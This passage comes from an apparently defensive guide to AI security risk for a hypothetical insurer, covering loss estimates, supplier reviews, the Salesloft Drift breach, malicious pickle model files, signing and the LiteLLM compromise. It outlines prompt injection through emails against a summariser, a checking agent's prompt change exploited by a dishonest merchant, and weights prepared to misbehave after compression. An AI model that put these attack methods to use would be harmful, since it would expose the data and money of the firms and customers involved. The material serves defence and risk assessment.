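The formula for the chance of at least one success assumes that the attempts are independent and that p is the same for all of them. The expected loss does not require independence. Suppose all 60 emails are copies of one text, and there is a 2% chance that this text works on the summariser every time and a 98% chance that it never works. The expected loss is still €240,000, but the chance of any success falls from 70% to 2%, and a bad year costs €12 million unless someone notices and stops the attack.

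Real attacks fall somewhere in between. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* found that repeated attempts were close to independent. Ten attempts with the more effective wordings succeeded at least once 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% when the attacker sent the same prompt each time. The competition also produced strategies that worked on several families of models, and attacks that beat the most robust model often worked on others. A criminal could therefore refine an email on another model first, which would make the insurer's p much higher than 2% from the first message.

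The formula also keeps k at 60, although attackers who succeed will probably send more. It assumes every success costs the same, but a second leak from the same mailbox might cost less than the first, and a leak of medical files could cost far more than €200,000.

### Choosing a response and recording who accepted it

There are four ways to respond to a risk. The insurer can avoid it by switching the summariser off, if the supplier provides a switch. It can reduce the risk with the filter or by closing the routes. It can transfer some of the cost through its own cyber insurance or a contract with the supplier, though customers' data would be just as exposed. Or it can accept the risk and do nothing more.

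ETSI lets operators weigh the cost of controls against their tolerance for risk, but warns that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk even with controls in place. For this threat, if the insurer closes the routes, the summariser is worth keeping if the staff time it saves each year is worth more than about €6,000 plus the cost of closing them. If the routes have to stay open, the time saved must be worth more than €240,000 a year, and the insurer should probably switch the summariser off.

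The assistant takes several kinds of action, so each kind needs its own decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A wrong answer about opening hours does little harm. Staff can reverse a change of address, but that doesn't recover a cheque already sent to the new one. The insurer might therefore let the assistant change addresses but hold payments for a few days after each change.

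The risk that remains is the residual risk, and a named person has to accept it. The agencies recommend that a firm define in its policies who owns the risk of its agents, and the same rule makes sense for the summariser. The owner should be a manager who answers for the loss and has the authority to switch the system off, which usually rules out the person who built it. The firm might record that, on a given date, the head of claims accepted an expected loss of €6,000 a year from leaks through the summariser, provided that the email program loads no remote images. A later administrator could then see from the record that turning images back on would cancel the acceptance.

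### When to reopen the assessment

An assessment describes a system on one day. Some events should reopen it at once:

| Event | Example at the insurer | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the summariser's model | p, in either direction |
| New tool | The assistant can now issue refunds | Loss per success |
| New data source | The summariser starts to read shared folders | Routes in, and how much can leak |
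| New permission | The assistant may change bank details | Loss per success |
| New use | Managers use fraud scores to price health cover | Who suffers from an error, and which laws apply |
| New prompt or setting | The insurer rewrites the assistant's instructions | p, and sometimes what the system may do |
| Newly published attack | Researchers publish a text that works on many models | p and k, for several systems at once |

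ETSI requires a firm to address the risks of a new or changed setting at any stage of a system's life. Small changes count too. Megas and colleagues write that it may be impossible to predict what a change to a model will do without making it and testing the result. They also note that new prompt-injection techniques are more likely to appear first in AI research papers than in the usual security bulletins, so the insurer has to follow that research or pay a service to do so.

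Prompt changes are easy to overlook because they can look like text edits. Aviv and colleagues built a demonstration in which a user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for at most $50. A second agent checks the shopping agent's proposed spending limit and must at first raise an alarm whenever it exceeds the user's. An update to the checking agent's prompt then lets it accept exceptions that seem justified by the circumstances. A dishonest merchant claims that the purchase may need a limit of up to $80, the checking agent raises no alarm, and the user approves the higher limit. The merchant then charges $80. The developers hadn't changed the model, the code or any permission, so an assessment that tracked only those would not have been reopened.

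Another case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows a gap in the table itself. A firm gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the purchasing agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

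A review at first deployment could have caught the excessive access, but not the other agents' trust, which did not exist yet. That trust grew without any new version, tool or permission for the purchasing agent, so none of the events in the table would have triggered a reassessment. The insurer therefore also needs to review its systems at fixed intervals. ETSI recommends regular reviews but does not specify how often. Once a year seems a reasonable minimum for the summariser, and the assistant probably needs more frequent reviews because it can change records.

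### Scoring by judgement and by rule

Many organisations score each threat and deal with the highest-scoring ones first, rather than estimating losses in euros. The scores often come from expert judgement, and experts can disagree widely. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) mentions a software flaw that one database scored 8.8 out of 10 and another 5.5, although both used CVSS, the standard severity scale. CVSS also suits some AI problems poorly. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* notes that version 3.1 has no direct way to represent an attacker who floods a model with prompts to run up its owner's bill.

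Scoring threats with fixed questions is meant to make judgements more consistent. In the study by Aviv and colleagues, one person scored the threats in the catalogue. To check whether others would reach the same severity bands, the researchers asked eight people to answer the same detailed questions about a sample of 25 threats, then calculated scores from their answers. This kind of test can show whether different people can repeat the scoring, but not whether attackers will prefer the highest-scoring threats.

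Rule-based scoring leaves less to the assessor's judgement. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) defines 62 controls, such as access control and limits on queries. An assessor scores each from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) by inspecting specified evidence, such as configuration files. Fixed rules then combine these into scores for the defences against each attack technique in ATLAS. A defence gets the score of its weakest mandatory control or its best alternative control, whichever is lower. If any core defence against a technique scores 0, the technique gets the top feasibility score of 3. Its feasibility score is 0 only when every core defence scores 3 and every optional one at least 2.

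Huang and colleagues tried this on five open-source AI projects, using the 15 controls they could check in public files. They then recalculated the results as if up to eight of them were at full strength. The total score, the sum of feasibility times impact across 54 techniques, fell for every project, from 198 to 184 for the best and from 324 to 266 for the worst. The highest score for any single technique stayed at the maximum in all five projects because some core defences were still missing, which an average would have hidden.

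The falling totals are weak evidence that the projects would be safer. Under the scoring rules, a stronger control provably never raises a feasibility score, so the totals could not have gone up. The results also depend on human choices. When the researchers treated every control as mandatory, all five projects scored the maximum of 324 both before and after the improvements. Two assessors who scored the same 30 items agreed exactly on only 60% of them, though they were within one level on 96.7%.

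For the fraud model, rule-based scoring would give the insurer a record that an auditor can retrace and compare with last year's. It would be much less useful for the summariser, because the insurer can see almost none of the supplier's evidence. Missing evidence counts as a missing control under these rules, so nearly every attack would look feasible. A judgement based on the data-flow drawing would be more informative for the summariser.

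### Whether scores predict incidents

Huang and colleagues' framework measures how well a system's visible controls withstand known attack techniques, but not how often anyone will try them. They state explicitly that it does not predict incident rates.

At least one large study has compared expert judgement with incident records. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a ranking of 20 risks by about 29 practitioners with one based on 6,639 reported incidents, which language models had sorted into categories. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two rankings scored 0.20. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the incident-based ranking, with a plausible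 range there from fourth to eighteenth.

This doesn't show that the experts were wrong. About 95% of the records came from databases of software vulnerabilities, and a firm that falls for a malicious email has little reason to file a report there. More than a third of the records did not concern weaknesses in language models. Lambros and Wilson also suggest that companies defend actively against prompt injection, which would leave fewer successful attacks to report, and that some threats are too new to appear in the records. The experts have biases too, such as giving weight to whatever they read about recently. The insurer should not move prompt injection down its list because of this study, nor should it treat the experts' ranking it first as a forecast.

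Some tools come closer to prediction. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given software flaw. That could help the insurer decide which server to patch first, but it doesn't estimate the risk from new wording in a malicious email. *RiskLens* (2026) presents a method that finds past AI incidents relevant to a product. Its developers trained it on data up to October 2024 and tested it on incidents documented from November 2024 to June 2026. They measured whether it picked relevant incidents, not whether it could predict which products would have one. The insurer could use such a method to find threats it had overlooked.

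Unlike all these scores, the loss estimate is something the insurer can check against its own records. If p is really 2%, five or more emails would succeed in fewer than one year in a hundred, so a year with five successes would be a strong reason to raise the estimate. A year with none would prove little, because a 2% rate produces such a year 30% of the time and the insurer may have missed a leak.

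## Reviewing suppliers and the AI embedded in their products

The insurer can inspect its fraud model, but for the assistant and the summariser it depends largely on what the suppliers disclose. ETSI requires due diligence on outside providers but lets the buyer decide what to ask. The eight questions below cover most of what the buyer needs to know. They are best asked in order, because an early answer can end the review. For example, if a supplier insists on training its models on customers' claims, there is little point in reading its test reports.

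### What to ask, and what a good answer contains

A supplier should be able to state where data goes and how long it stays there. A good answer gives a country and a number of days separately for customers' messages, the model's replies, logs and backups. It also includes exceptions, such as conversations the supplier keeps longer because a filter flagged them as abuse. Under ETSI's standard, an outside developer has to tell the operator how it uses, accesses and stores data.

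Reviewers should ask separately whether the supplier trains models on customer data, because a promise to use data only "to improve our services" may allow it. The supplier should rule out training on messages, replies and user ratings, and hold its own suppliers to the same rule. Opting out after training has begun is less useful because it is hard to remove what a model has learned.

The buyer should ask how the supplier keeps its customers' data separate. The separation should be enforced outside the model, for example by a database that returns only the records of the customer whose software sent the request. If the supplier only instructs the model not to mention other customers, a prompt injection may override the instruction. Search indexes and stored replies need the same separation as the main database.

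The supplier will have its own suppliers. In a good answer, it names each one, describes what data that company receives, and promises notice before adding another. NIST's control on supplier reviews, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) reproduces, also covers how well a supplier can assess its own second- and third-tier suppliers. Lists of these suppliers go out of date quickly. Salesloft, a sales-software company, added three such suppliers between February and May 2026, including a chatbot maker, according to its *Trust Center*.

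Test results mean little without a version number. The supplier should state which version it tested and when, which attacks it tried, how many attempts it made and how often they succeeded. It should also say whether the tested system had the same filters and tools as the one on sale.

The review should also cover how the supplier announces changes. The best arrangement is a fixed model version that customers can keep using for some months while they test its replacement. ETSI recommends that developers offer previews and this kind of versioned access. It also requires operators to tell end-users before a model is updated, which the insurer can do only if the supplier tells it first.

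The supplier's policy for reporting flaws should give the buyer a contact address, a response time and a promise to warn other customers. The buyer should also ask whether the policy covers prompt injection, because a supplier whose policy was written for ordinary software may treat a model's manipulation as odd behaviour rather than a vulnerability.

Finally, the customer should check whether it can switch the AI off. The supplier should explain whether the switch works for the whole firm or only for individual users, whether it stops the processing or just hides the button, and whether an update can turn the feature on again.

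### Features that arrive after the purchase

The summariser never went through any of this, because the insurer reviewed the office software before the feature existed. ETSI has no provision specifically for a supplier that adds AI to a product already in use. Its rules on inventories and new settings apply, but only once somebody notices the change.

A supplier that adds an AI company to its list of sub-processors (other firms that handle the customer's data) is probably about to add an AI feature, so notices of new sub-processors can give earlier warning than release notes or settings. The insurer could have the purchasing department forward these notices to the security team. It could also keep a test account with no real mail and compare the account's menus and settings before and after each update.

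The manager who owns the business process should approve a feature after the security and data-protection staff have reviewed it. The administrator who finds the switch shouldn't decide alone, because an administrator can judge the settings but not whether claims staff need summaries of medical letters. The feature should stay off until it is approved. If it is already running, the insurer should switch it off before asking the eight questions. Staff managed without summaries before, so a two-week wait does little harm.

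If the AI feature can't be switched off, the insurer can reduce what it reads, for instance by moving medical correspondence to a system without it, and close the routes by which data could leave. It can also tell staff never to approve a payment on the basis of the feature's summaries. It should ask the supplier in writing for an off switch and record any refusal. If the remaining risk is too high, the insurer has to stop using the product, which may take until the contract ends. Until then, a named manager has to accept the risk, as for any other residual risk.

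### Models inside devices

If the footage from the entrance camera stays in the building, many of the questions about data become easier. Other questions take their place.

A camera without an internet connection gets its updates from a technician or a memory stick, so the buyer should ask who installs them and how the camera verifies that they are genuine. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they hand over. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and if it doesn't match the published one, the file has changed. The camera itself should also reject any update that lacks the maker's digital signature. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends checking a sample of AI chips before acceptance, including whether they reject unsigned code. The insurer could test one camera in the same way before it buys twenty.

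Encrypting the model's weights with a key held in a protected chip makes it harder, but not impossible, for someone who buys the same camera to extract them. The insurer should assume that attackers can study the weights and look for a face or pattern that fools the camera, so the camera shouldn't be the only check before a door opens. The insurer should also ask whether all units share a password or key, because extracting it from one camera would then open the rest.

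Support may end long before the hardware fails. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will generally require at least five years of security updates, but a camera can stay in use for ten. The buyer needs a written end date for support that covers the model as well as the other software, because a maker could keep patching the operating system without ever retraining the model. ETSI requires developers to have contingency plans for systems they cannot update. The insurer also needs its own plan, such as posting a guard at the door until it replaces the camera.

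### What the evidence is worth

Most reviews begin with a questionnaire. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the GovAI FactSheet, a widely used set of 23 open-ended questions that US state and local governments send to AI suppliers. They read 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from suppliers and public agencies. The answers often lacked the detail on design, evaluation or governance that a buyer would need. Agencies wanted the form for due diligence, while suppliers often saw it as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. Legal risk and competition also gave suppliers reasons to be vague, and the coalition that runs the scheme mainly checks that the forms are complete.

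These answers were voluntary and often public, so a supplier might disclose more under a confidentiality agreement. Even so, Kuehnert and colleagues found the form more useful for starting a conversation than for assessing risk. The insurer could use it as the agenda for a call with the supplier's engineers and ask for a document to support each important answer.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working system for managing information security. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the equivalent for managing AI. Neither certificate shows that a particular model resists attack, and each covers only the scope written on it, which may leave out a newly launched AI service.

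Audit reports are more specific. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, a common format among cloud suppliers, an auditor tests named controls over a period of months and lists the ones that failed. The insurer should read that list first, then check the dates covered and which of the supplier's own suppliers the auditor left out. Such a report can show that the supplier removes former employees' access, but it rarely shows how often malicious messages fool the model.

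Auditors don't yet have a settled method for reviewing AI systems. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the most important things to develop. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for a firm that sells such audits. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim and Lai, 2026) proposes a process with separate interviews for each group involved in a system and a report modelled on business accounting. Early evidence suggests that the process finds problems specific to a system, but it is still a prototype.

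Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model, and system cards, which also cover the software around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that firms need system cards because much of the risk arises where the model interacts with data and other software. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's outputs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that developers often train a model on text or feedback from other models but rarely disclose this in a standard way, so a buyer can't tell where the model's safety behaviour came from.

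A large supplier's card may be fuller than these, but it will still describe the supplier's test set-up, which lacks the insurer's instructions and connection to policy records. Only the insurer's own tests cover the assistant with both in place. A tester can check whether the assistant can be made to reveal another customer's policy, though the result covers only one version on one day. Testing the assistant can't establish how long the supplier keeps the messages or whether it trains on them.

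### Contract terms, and what to do without them

A buyer needs an enforceable commitment from the supplier on anything it can't test itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends contract terms on training, the supplier's own suppliers, logging, breach notices and indemnities. The table adds terms on model changes and on leaving the supplier, along with suggestions for small buyers who are offered only the supplier's standard contract.

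| Subject | Term to ask for | If the supplier won't negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No training on customer data, with a right to audit | Pick a plan whose standard terms exclude training; remove names and policy numbers before sending text |
| Further suppliers | Approval before a new one receives data | Subscribe to notices and decide in advance who may disconnect the service |
| Model changes | A fixed version, a notice period and time to test | Run the same short set of tests every week to catch silent changes |
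| Breaches | Notice early enough for the buyer's own legal deadline, 72 hours under EU data-protection law | Monitor the supplier's security page and the buyer's own logs |
| Logs | Enough detail to investigate an incident | Record prompts and replies in the buyer's own software |
| Claims by others | Compensation if the model's output or training data leads to a lawsuit | Check the buyer's insurance; keep the AI away from uses likely to cause claims |
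| Leaving | Deletion of data and a working off switch | Keep a manual process ready |

Some of these terms offer limited protection. The insurer would probably never notice if a supplier broke its promise not to train on messages, and few customers have the staff to use a right to audit. An indemnity covers losses from a leak but doesn't prevent one. The measures in the last column can therefore be worth taking even when the supplier agrees to every term.

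Small buyers can also act together. The GovAI Coalition has more than 600 public-sector members, and suppliers that want to join or sell to its members have had to complete the FactSheet first. An association of small insurers could make a similar demand and ask for more than a completed form.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers reached many companies' records through Drift, an AI chat product from Salesloft that answers visitors on its customers' websites. There was no sign that the attackers had manipulated Drift's model. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. These connections relied on OAuth access tokens, so anyone who held a customer's token could use that customer's connection.

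The intrusion had begun months earlier, on 22 March 2025, according to Mandiant, the security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate. From March to June the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores program code. According to Salesloft, the attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or why the customers' tokens were in the cloud environment. Mandiant's final summary mentions the use of Salesloft's GitHub access tokens but not how the attacker obtained them.

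Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) of Google report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts from customers ran from 8 to 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

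Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published an hour-by-hour account of the theft. It used Drift so that website visitors could contact it. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August, spent parts of the next few days learning how the system was organised, and on 17 August copied the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Customers had sometimes pasted secrets into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

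Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. They notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the theft, and Cloudflare told its affected customers on 2 September. A warning on 20 August would have been too late to protect the support cases, but it would have given Cloudflare three more days to replace the exposed tokens.

The early notices also understated the incident's scope. Salesloft first told customers that the incident affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that it was affected, but investigated anyway and found one exposed email account.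 Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

Some customers escaped because of choices they had made earlier. Sophos used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce (Sophos, 2025). Okta, which sells login software, had made the connection, and the attacker tried to use Okta's token. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attempt failed because Okta's Salesforce system accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta has a commercial interest in access controls, but the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) recommends the same restriction. Many firms don't use it because, as CyberScoop reported, it takes laborious manual work and needs every supplier's cooperation.

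A buyer that had asked Salesloft only about chat data, training and model tests would have missed the danger. The stolen data was mostly in Salesforce, and testing the chatbot would not have revealed that someone could steal its tokens. Buyers reviewing any connected AI product therefore also need to ask which credentials for their other systems the supplier will hold, and whether they can limit where those credentials work.

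Okta had been asking the second of these questions before the breach. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), since late 2023 it has required its critical software suppliers to support restrictions on the addresses from which programs can connect, central login, automatic removal of old accounts and detailed logs. Drift had published the addresses it used, so customers could have set up the restriction in advance. In late October 2025, attackers stole tokens in the same way from Gainsight, another supplier to Salesforce customers, and Okta again avoided a breach.

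Even a small supplier that has no contract with the company can cause this kind of damage. In April 2026 Vercel (2026), a web-hosting company, traced a breach to Context.ai, a small AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker went from the tool to the employee's Google account, then to the employee's Vercel account, and then to customers' stored settings, some of which contained keys. Salesloft announced in 2026 that it would gradually retire Drift and refer Drift's customers to another AI company, 1mind, so those customers have a new supplier to review.

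### The insurer's decision on its assistant

Suppose the assistant's supplier gives mostly good answers. It processes messages in the EU, deletes them after 30 days and doesn't train on them. It offers fixed model versions and gives 60 days' notice before withdrawing one. But it won't disclose where its training data came from, and its latest prompt-injection results are for the previous version. It doesn't negotiate its terms with customers of the insurer's size.

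ETSI doesn't define when a component is poorly documented, but an undisclosed training set and out-of-date test results are reason enough to treat the model as poorly documented. The insurer may still use the model, but it has to justify the choice in writing, carry out a risk assessment, put mitigating controls in place and share the documentation with end-users in an accessible form. ETSI's example of a justification is that no other supplier offers the component.

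The insurer approves the assistant on three conditions. The token for the policy database stays on the insurer's own server, so a thief who broke into the supplier would not find it there, as the thief did at Drift. The insurer's software sends the model only the policy of the customer who is logged in, and checks every change the model requests. And the insurer tests the current version itself before relying on it. A break-in at the supplier could still expose up to 30 days of messages, and that risk needs an owner. The justification might read:

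> Our reply assistant uses an outside supplier's language model. The supplier does not disclose the sources of its training data and has no published prompt-injection results for the current version. We considered two other suppliers. One disclosed no more than this supplier does, and the other would not rule out training on our customers' messages. We tested the current version ourselves in November 2026. The assistant can see only the policy of the customer it is talking to, and we hold payments for five days after it changes an address. The head of customer service accepts the remaining risk until 30 June 2027 or until the model version changes, whichever comes first.

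The assistant's end-users are the insurer's customers and the staff who use the assistant. ETSI's wording does not make clear whether they must also receive the risk assessment, which could help an attacker if it listed the attack prompts that succeeded in testing. The insurer could publish the justification, link to it from the chat window and keep the detailed test results internal. When the supplier announces the next version, the insurer will have 60 days to test it and write a new justification, or to go back to having staff write the replies.

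## Checking training data, model files and software components

Suppose the insurer's data scientists want the fraud model to use the written description in each claim as well as the figures. Training a language model for this would cost too much, so they go to Hugging Face and choose an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. It turns each description into a list of numbers, which the fraud model takes as extra input. The fraud model, which the insurer had built entirely by itself, will now contain a component made by strangers, and there is no supplier to answer a questionnaire.

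The downloaded folder contains the model's weights, settings, a file that defines how to split text into tokens, and perhaps some Python code. The team also has to install open-source packages to load and run the model. Attackers sometimes upload models under names that resemble well-known ones, so the team first checks that the account that uploaded the model belongs to its developer.

### Files that run code when opened

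Some model file formats can hold instructions as well as weights. The most common is pickle, the Python language's own format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. Some instructions make Python find a function by name and call it. Legitimate files need this to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can name almost any function, including one that runs commands on the computer. A malicious model can therefore take over a data scientist's machine as soon as they load it. Researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give an outsider remote control.

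Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file contains the weights and a short description of how they are arranged. The loading program only copies numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. The loading program could still have a bug, although independent auditors have reviewed the format.

Pickle has been slow to disappear. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, about 44.9% of them contained a pickle model, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only as pickle. Many repositories keep an old pickle copy beside the safetensors file, so the insurer should set its software to refuse all pickle files.

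People who have to load pickle files have had two kinds of protection, scanners and restricted loaders. Scanners look for a list of functions known to be dangerous, but an attacker can use functions that are not on the list. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has a loader that allows only a short list of safe functions. This loader has been the default since November 2024, but it blocks some legitimate models. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 15.4% contained a model it could not load. At least one library turns the protection off so that its models still work.

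PickleBall analyses each library's source code to list the functions that a benign model of that type needs, and blocks the rest. In a test on 252 benign and 84 malicious models, it stopped all the malicious ones and correctly loaded 79.8% of the benign ones.

PickleBall's perfect score against the 84 malicious models is less impressive than it looks, because existing scanners had already found 82 of them and none had been designed to get past PickleBall. An attacker who knew about the tool might find a harmful way to combine permitted functions, though Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack. PickleBall also checks only the code in the file, so a backdoor in the weights would pass, as it would in a safetensors file.

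The insurer picks a model available in the safetensors format. If only a pickle version existed, the team could convert it on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or network connection, and keep only the converted file. The team should also refuse to run any Python code from the repository, because safetensors makes only the weights file safe to open.

### Hashes, signatures and build records

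The team next has to check that it received the file the developer published. A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged only if the published hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't edit. Someone who breaks into the developer's Hugging Face account can replace both the model and the hash beside it.

A digital signature deals with this problem. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who controls the account but does not have the private key cannot produce a valid signature.

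A model consists of several files, and signing each one separately would make it easier to mix files from different versions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing them as a unit. The signing program computes a hash for every file and signs the list of hashes. The insurer's software then checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. If anyone has altered a file, the check fails.

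The insurer also has to decide in advance whose signatures it accepts, because a criminal can sign a malicious model with his own key and the signature will be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, therefore tells users to check the signer's identity before they check the files. It recommends verifying a model straight after download and again just before loading it, in case someone has changed it in between. Many operators have to set up these checks themselves. The chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking those signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual.

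A signature "cannot answer every question" that users have about a model, as Google (2023) wrote when promoting model signing. A signed build record adds information about how the file was made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the contents of such a record in SLSA, a widely used framework: the system that built the file, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components it used. The insurer's training server could produce such a record after every training round, with the hashes of the claims data and the downloaded text model. If a fraud model appeared in production without a valid record, the team would know that someone had bypassed the training server.

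| Successful check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the published hash | Who published the hash, and whether an attacker replaced it |
| Signature | Someone with a particular key signed exactly these files | Whether the signer is honest, whether a thief used the key, and whether the model is harmless |
| Signed build record | The signer vouches that a particular system made the file from the listed inputs | Whether the inputs were harmless and the system secure |
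| Signed test result | The signer vouches for a particular score | Whether the test was any good |

If the developer has kept its key safe, a valid signature shows who published the model and that nobody has changed it since. But a developer who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still sign the backdoored model, and the model will pass every check in the table.

### Compressed copies

The original weights may need more memory than the insurer's server has. Many users with this problem download a quantized copy, whose weights are rounded to take up only about four bits each. Someone other than the developer usually makes the copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but a dishonest person could do that just as easily.

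An outsider could check a compressed copy by compressing the original in the same way and comparing the result with the copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for compressed copies, and found that none recorded everything needed for this check. All of them left out the build environment, such as the compiler settings used to build the compression program. These settings affect how a computer rounds intermediate results, and small differences in rounding can change the stored weights. The omission is partly due to the format, because GGUF has no field for this information.

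Some of the copies can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the target four-bit files. After they supplied two missing details, including the compiler setting, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on x86 processors, the usual kind in servers. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. The most common compression tool does not yet use that setting by default.

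For now, the insurer is better off downloading the signed original and compressing it in-house. It then needs to test the compressed version, because an attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full size and badly after compression. Repeating the compression would not reveal this attack, since the compression step has not been tampered with.

### The LiteLLM compromise

The packages that a firm installs to run a model can be more dangerous than the model. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source package that lets a program call language models from many suppliers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. Both were designed to steal passwords, cloud keys and access tokens.

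LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written while the investigation was still open, links the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used while building its software. The maintainers believe the attackers obtained publishing credentials through Trivy. The attackers appear to have uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. The public source code was clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Signed build records could have exposed the packages if LiteLLM had issued them, customers had checked them, and the attackers had been unable to forge one.

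FutureSearch (2026), an AI company, was the first to report the compromise to PyPI. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to English health organisations, gives almost three hours, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. LiteLLM warned anyone who had installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00 UTC, so a firm checking its records should use the longest of these periods.

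Firms that had specified an exact earlier version of LiteLLM, a practice called pinning, were safe. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was safe for the same reason. Firms that let the installer fetch the newest version were exposed, including some that had LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. Pinning works better with a hash, because the installation then also fails if someone changes the contents of the approved version.

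An attack like this could defeat the insurer's precaution of keeping the assistant's database token on its own server, because a malicious package there could read the token. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it. It has since rebuilt its release process and now signs its container images.

### A bill of materials for AI

When a compromise like LiteLLM's becomes public, a firm first has to find out whether it uses the package anywhere. With an up-to-date bill of materials for each system, it can search for the name and version. For an AI system, the bill also covers models and datasets, so the insurer can do the same if someone discovers a backdoor in the text model. Part of the fraud model's bill might look like this, with invented details:

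| Field | Fraud-scoring model | Downloaded text model | Claims dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 4.0 | 1.2 | Copy of 1 September 2026 |
| Producer | The insurer | Outside developer | The insurer's claims department |
| Hash (shortened) | 7d1e…a904 | c35b…12f8 | 09af…6e7d |
| Origin | Text model 1.2 and claims dataset | Training data unknown | Claims closed from 2021 to 2025, labelled by investigators |
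| Licence | Internal use | Apache 2.0 | Internal use |
| Sensitive data | Learned from personal data | Unknown | Personal and medical data |
| Known limits | Not tested on commercial policies | English descriptions only | Few confirmed fraud cases before 2023 |

The full bill of materials would also list every software package with its version and hash. The insurer would store it in CycloneDX or SPDX, the two main machine-readable formats, so security tools can search it.

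Governments published two relevant lists of fields in 2026. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued 50 "minimum elements" for AI, which cover the bill of materials itself, the system, its models, datasets and infrastructure, its security, and its performance. In July, CISA and agencies from several other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), the July list replaces a US list from 2021 and applies to all software, including AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) adds that AI systems may need further elements. The insurer can therefore use the July list for its software packages and choose additional fields for models and data from the May list.

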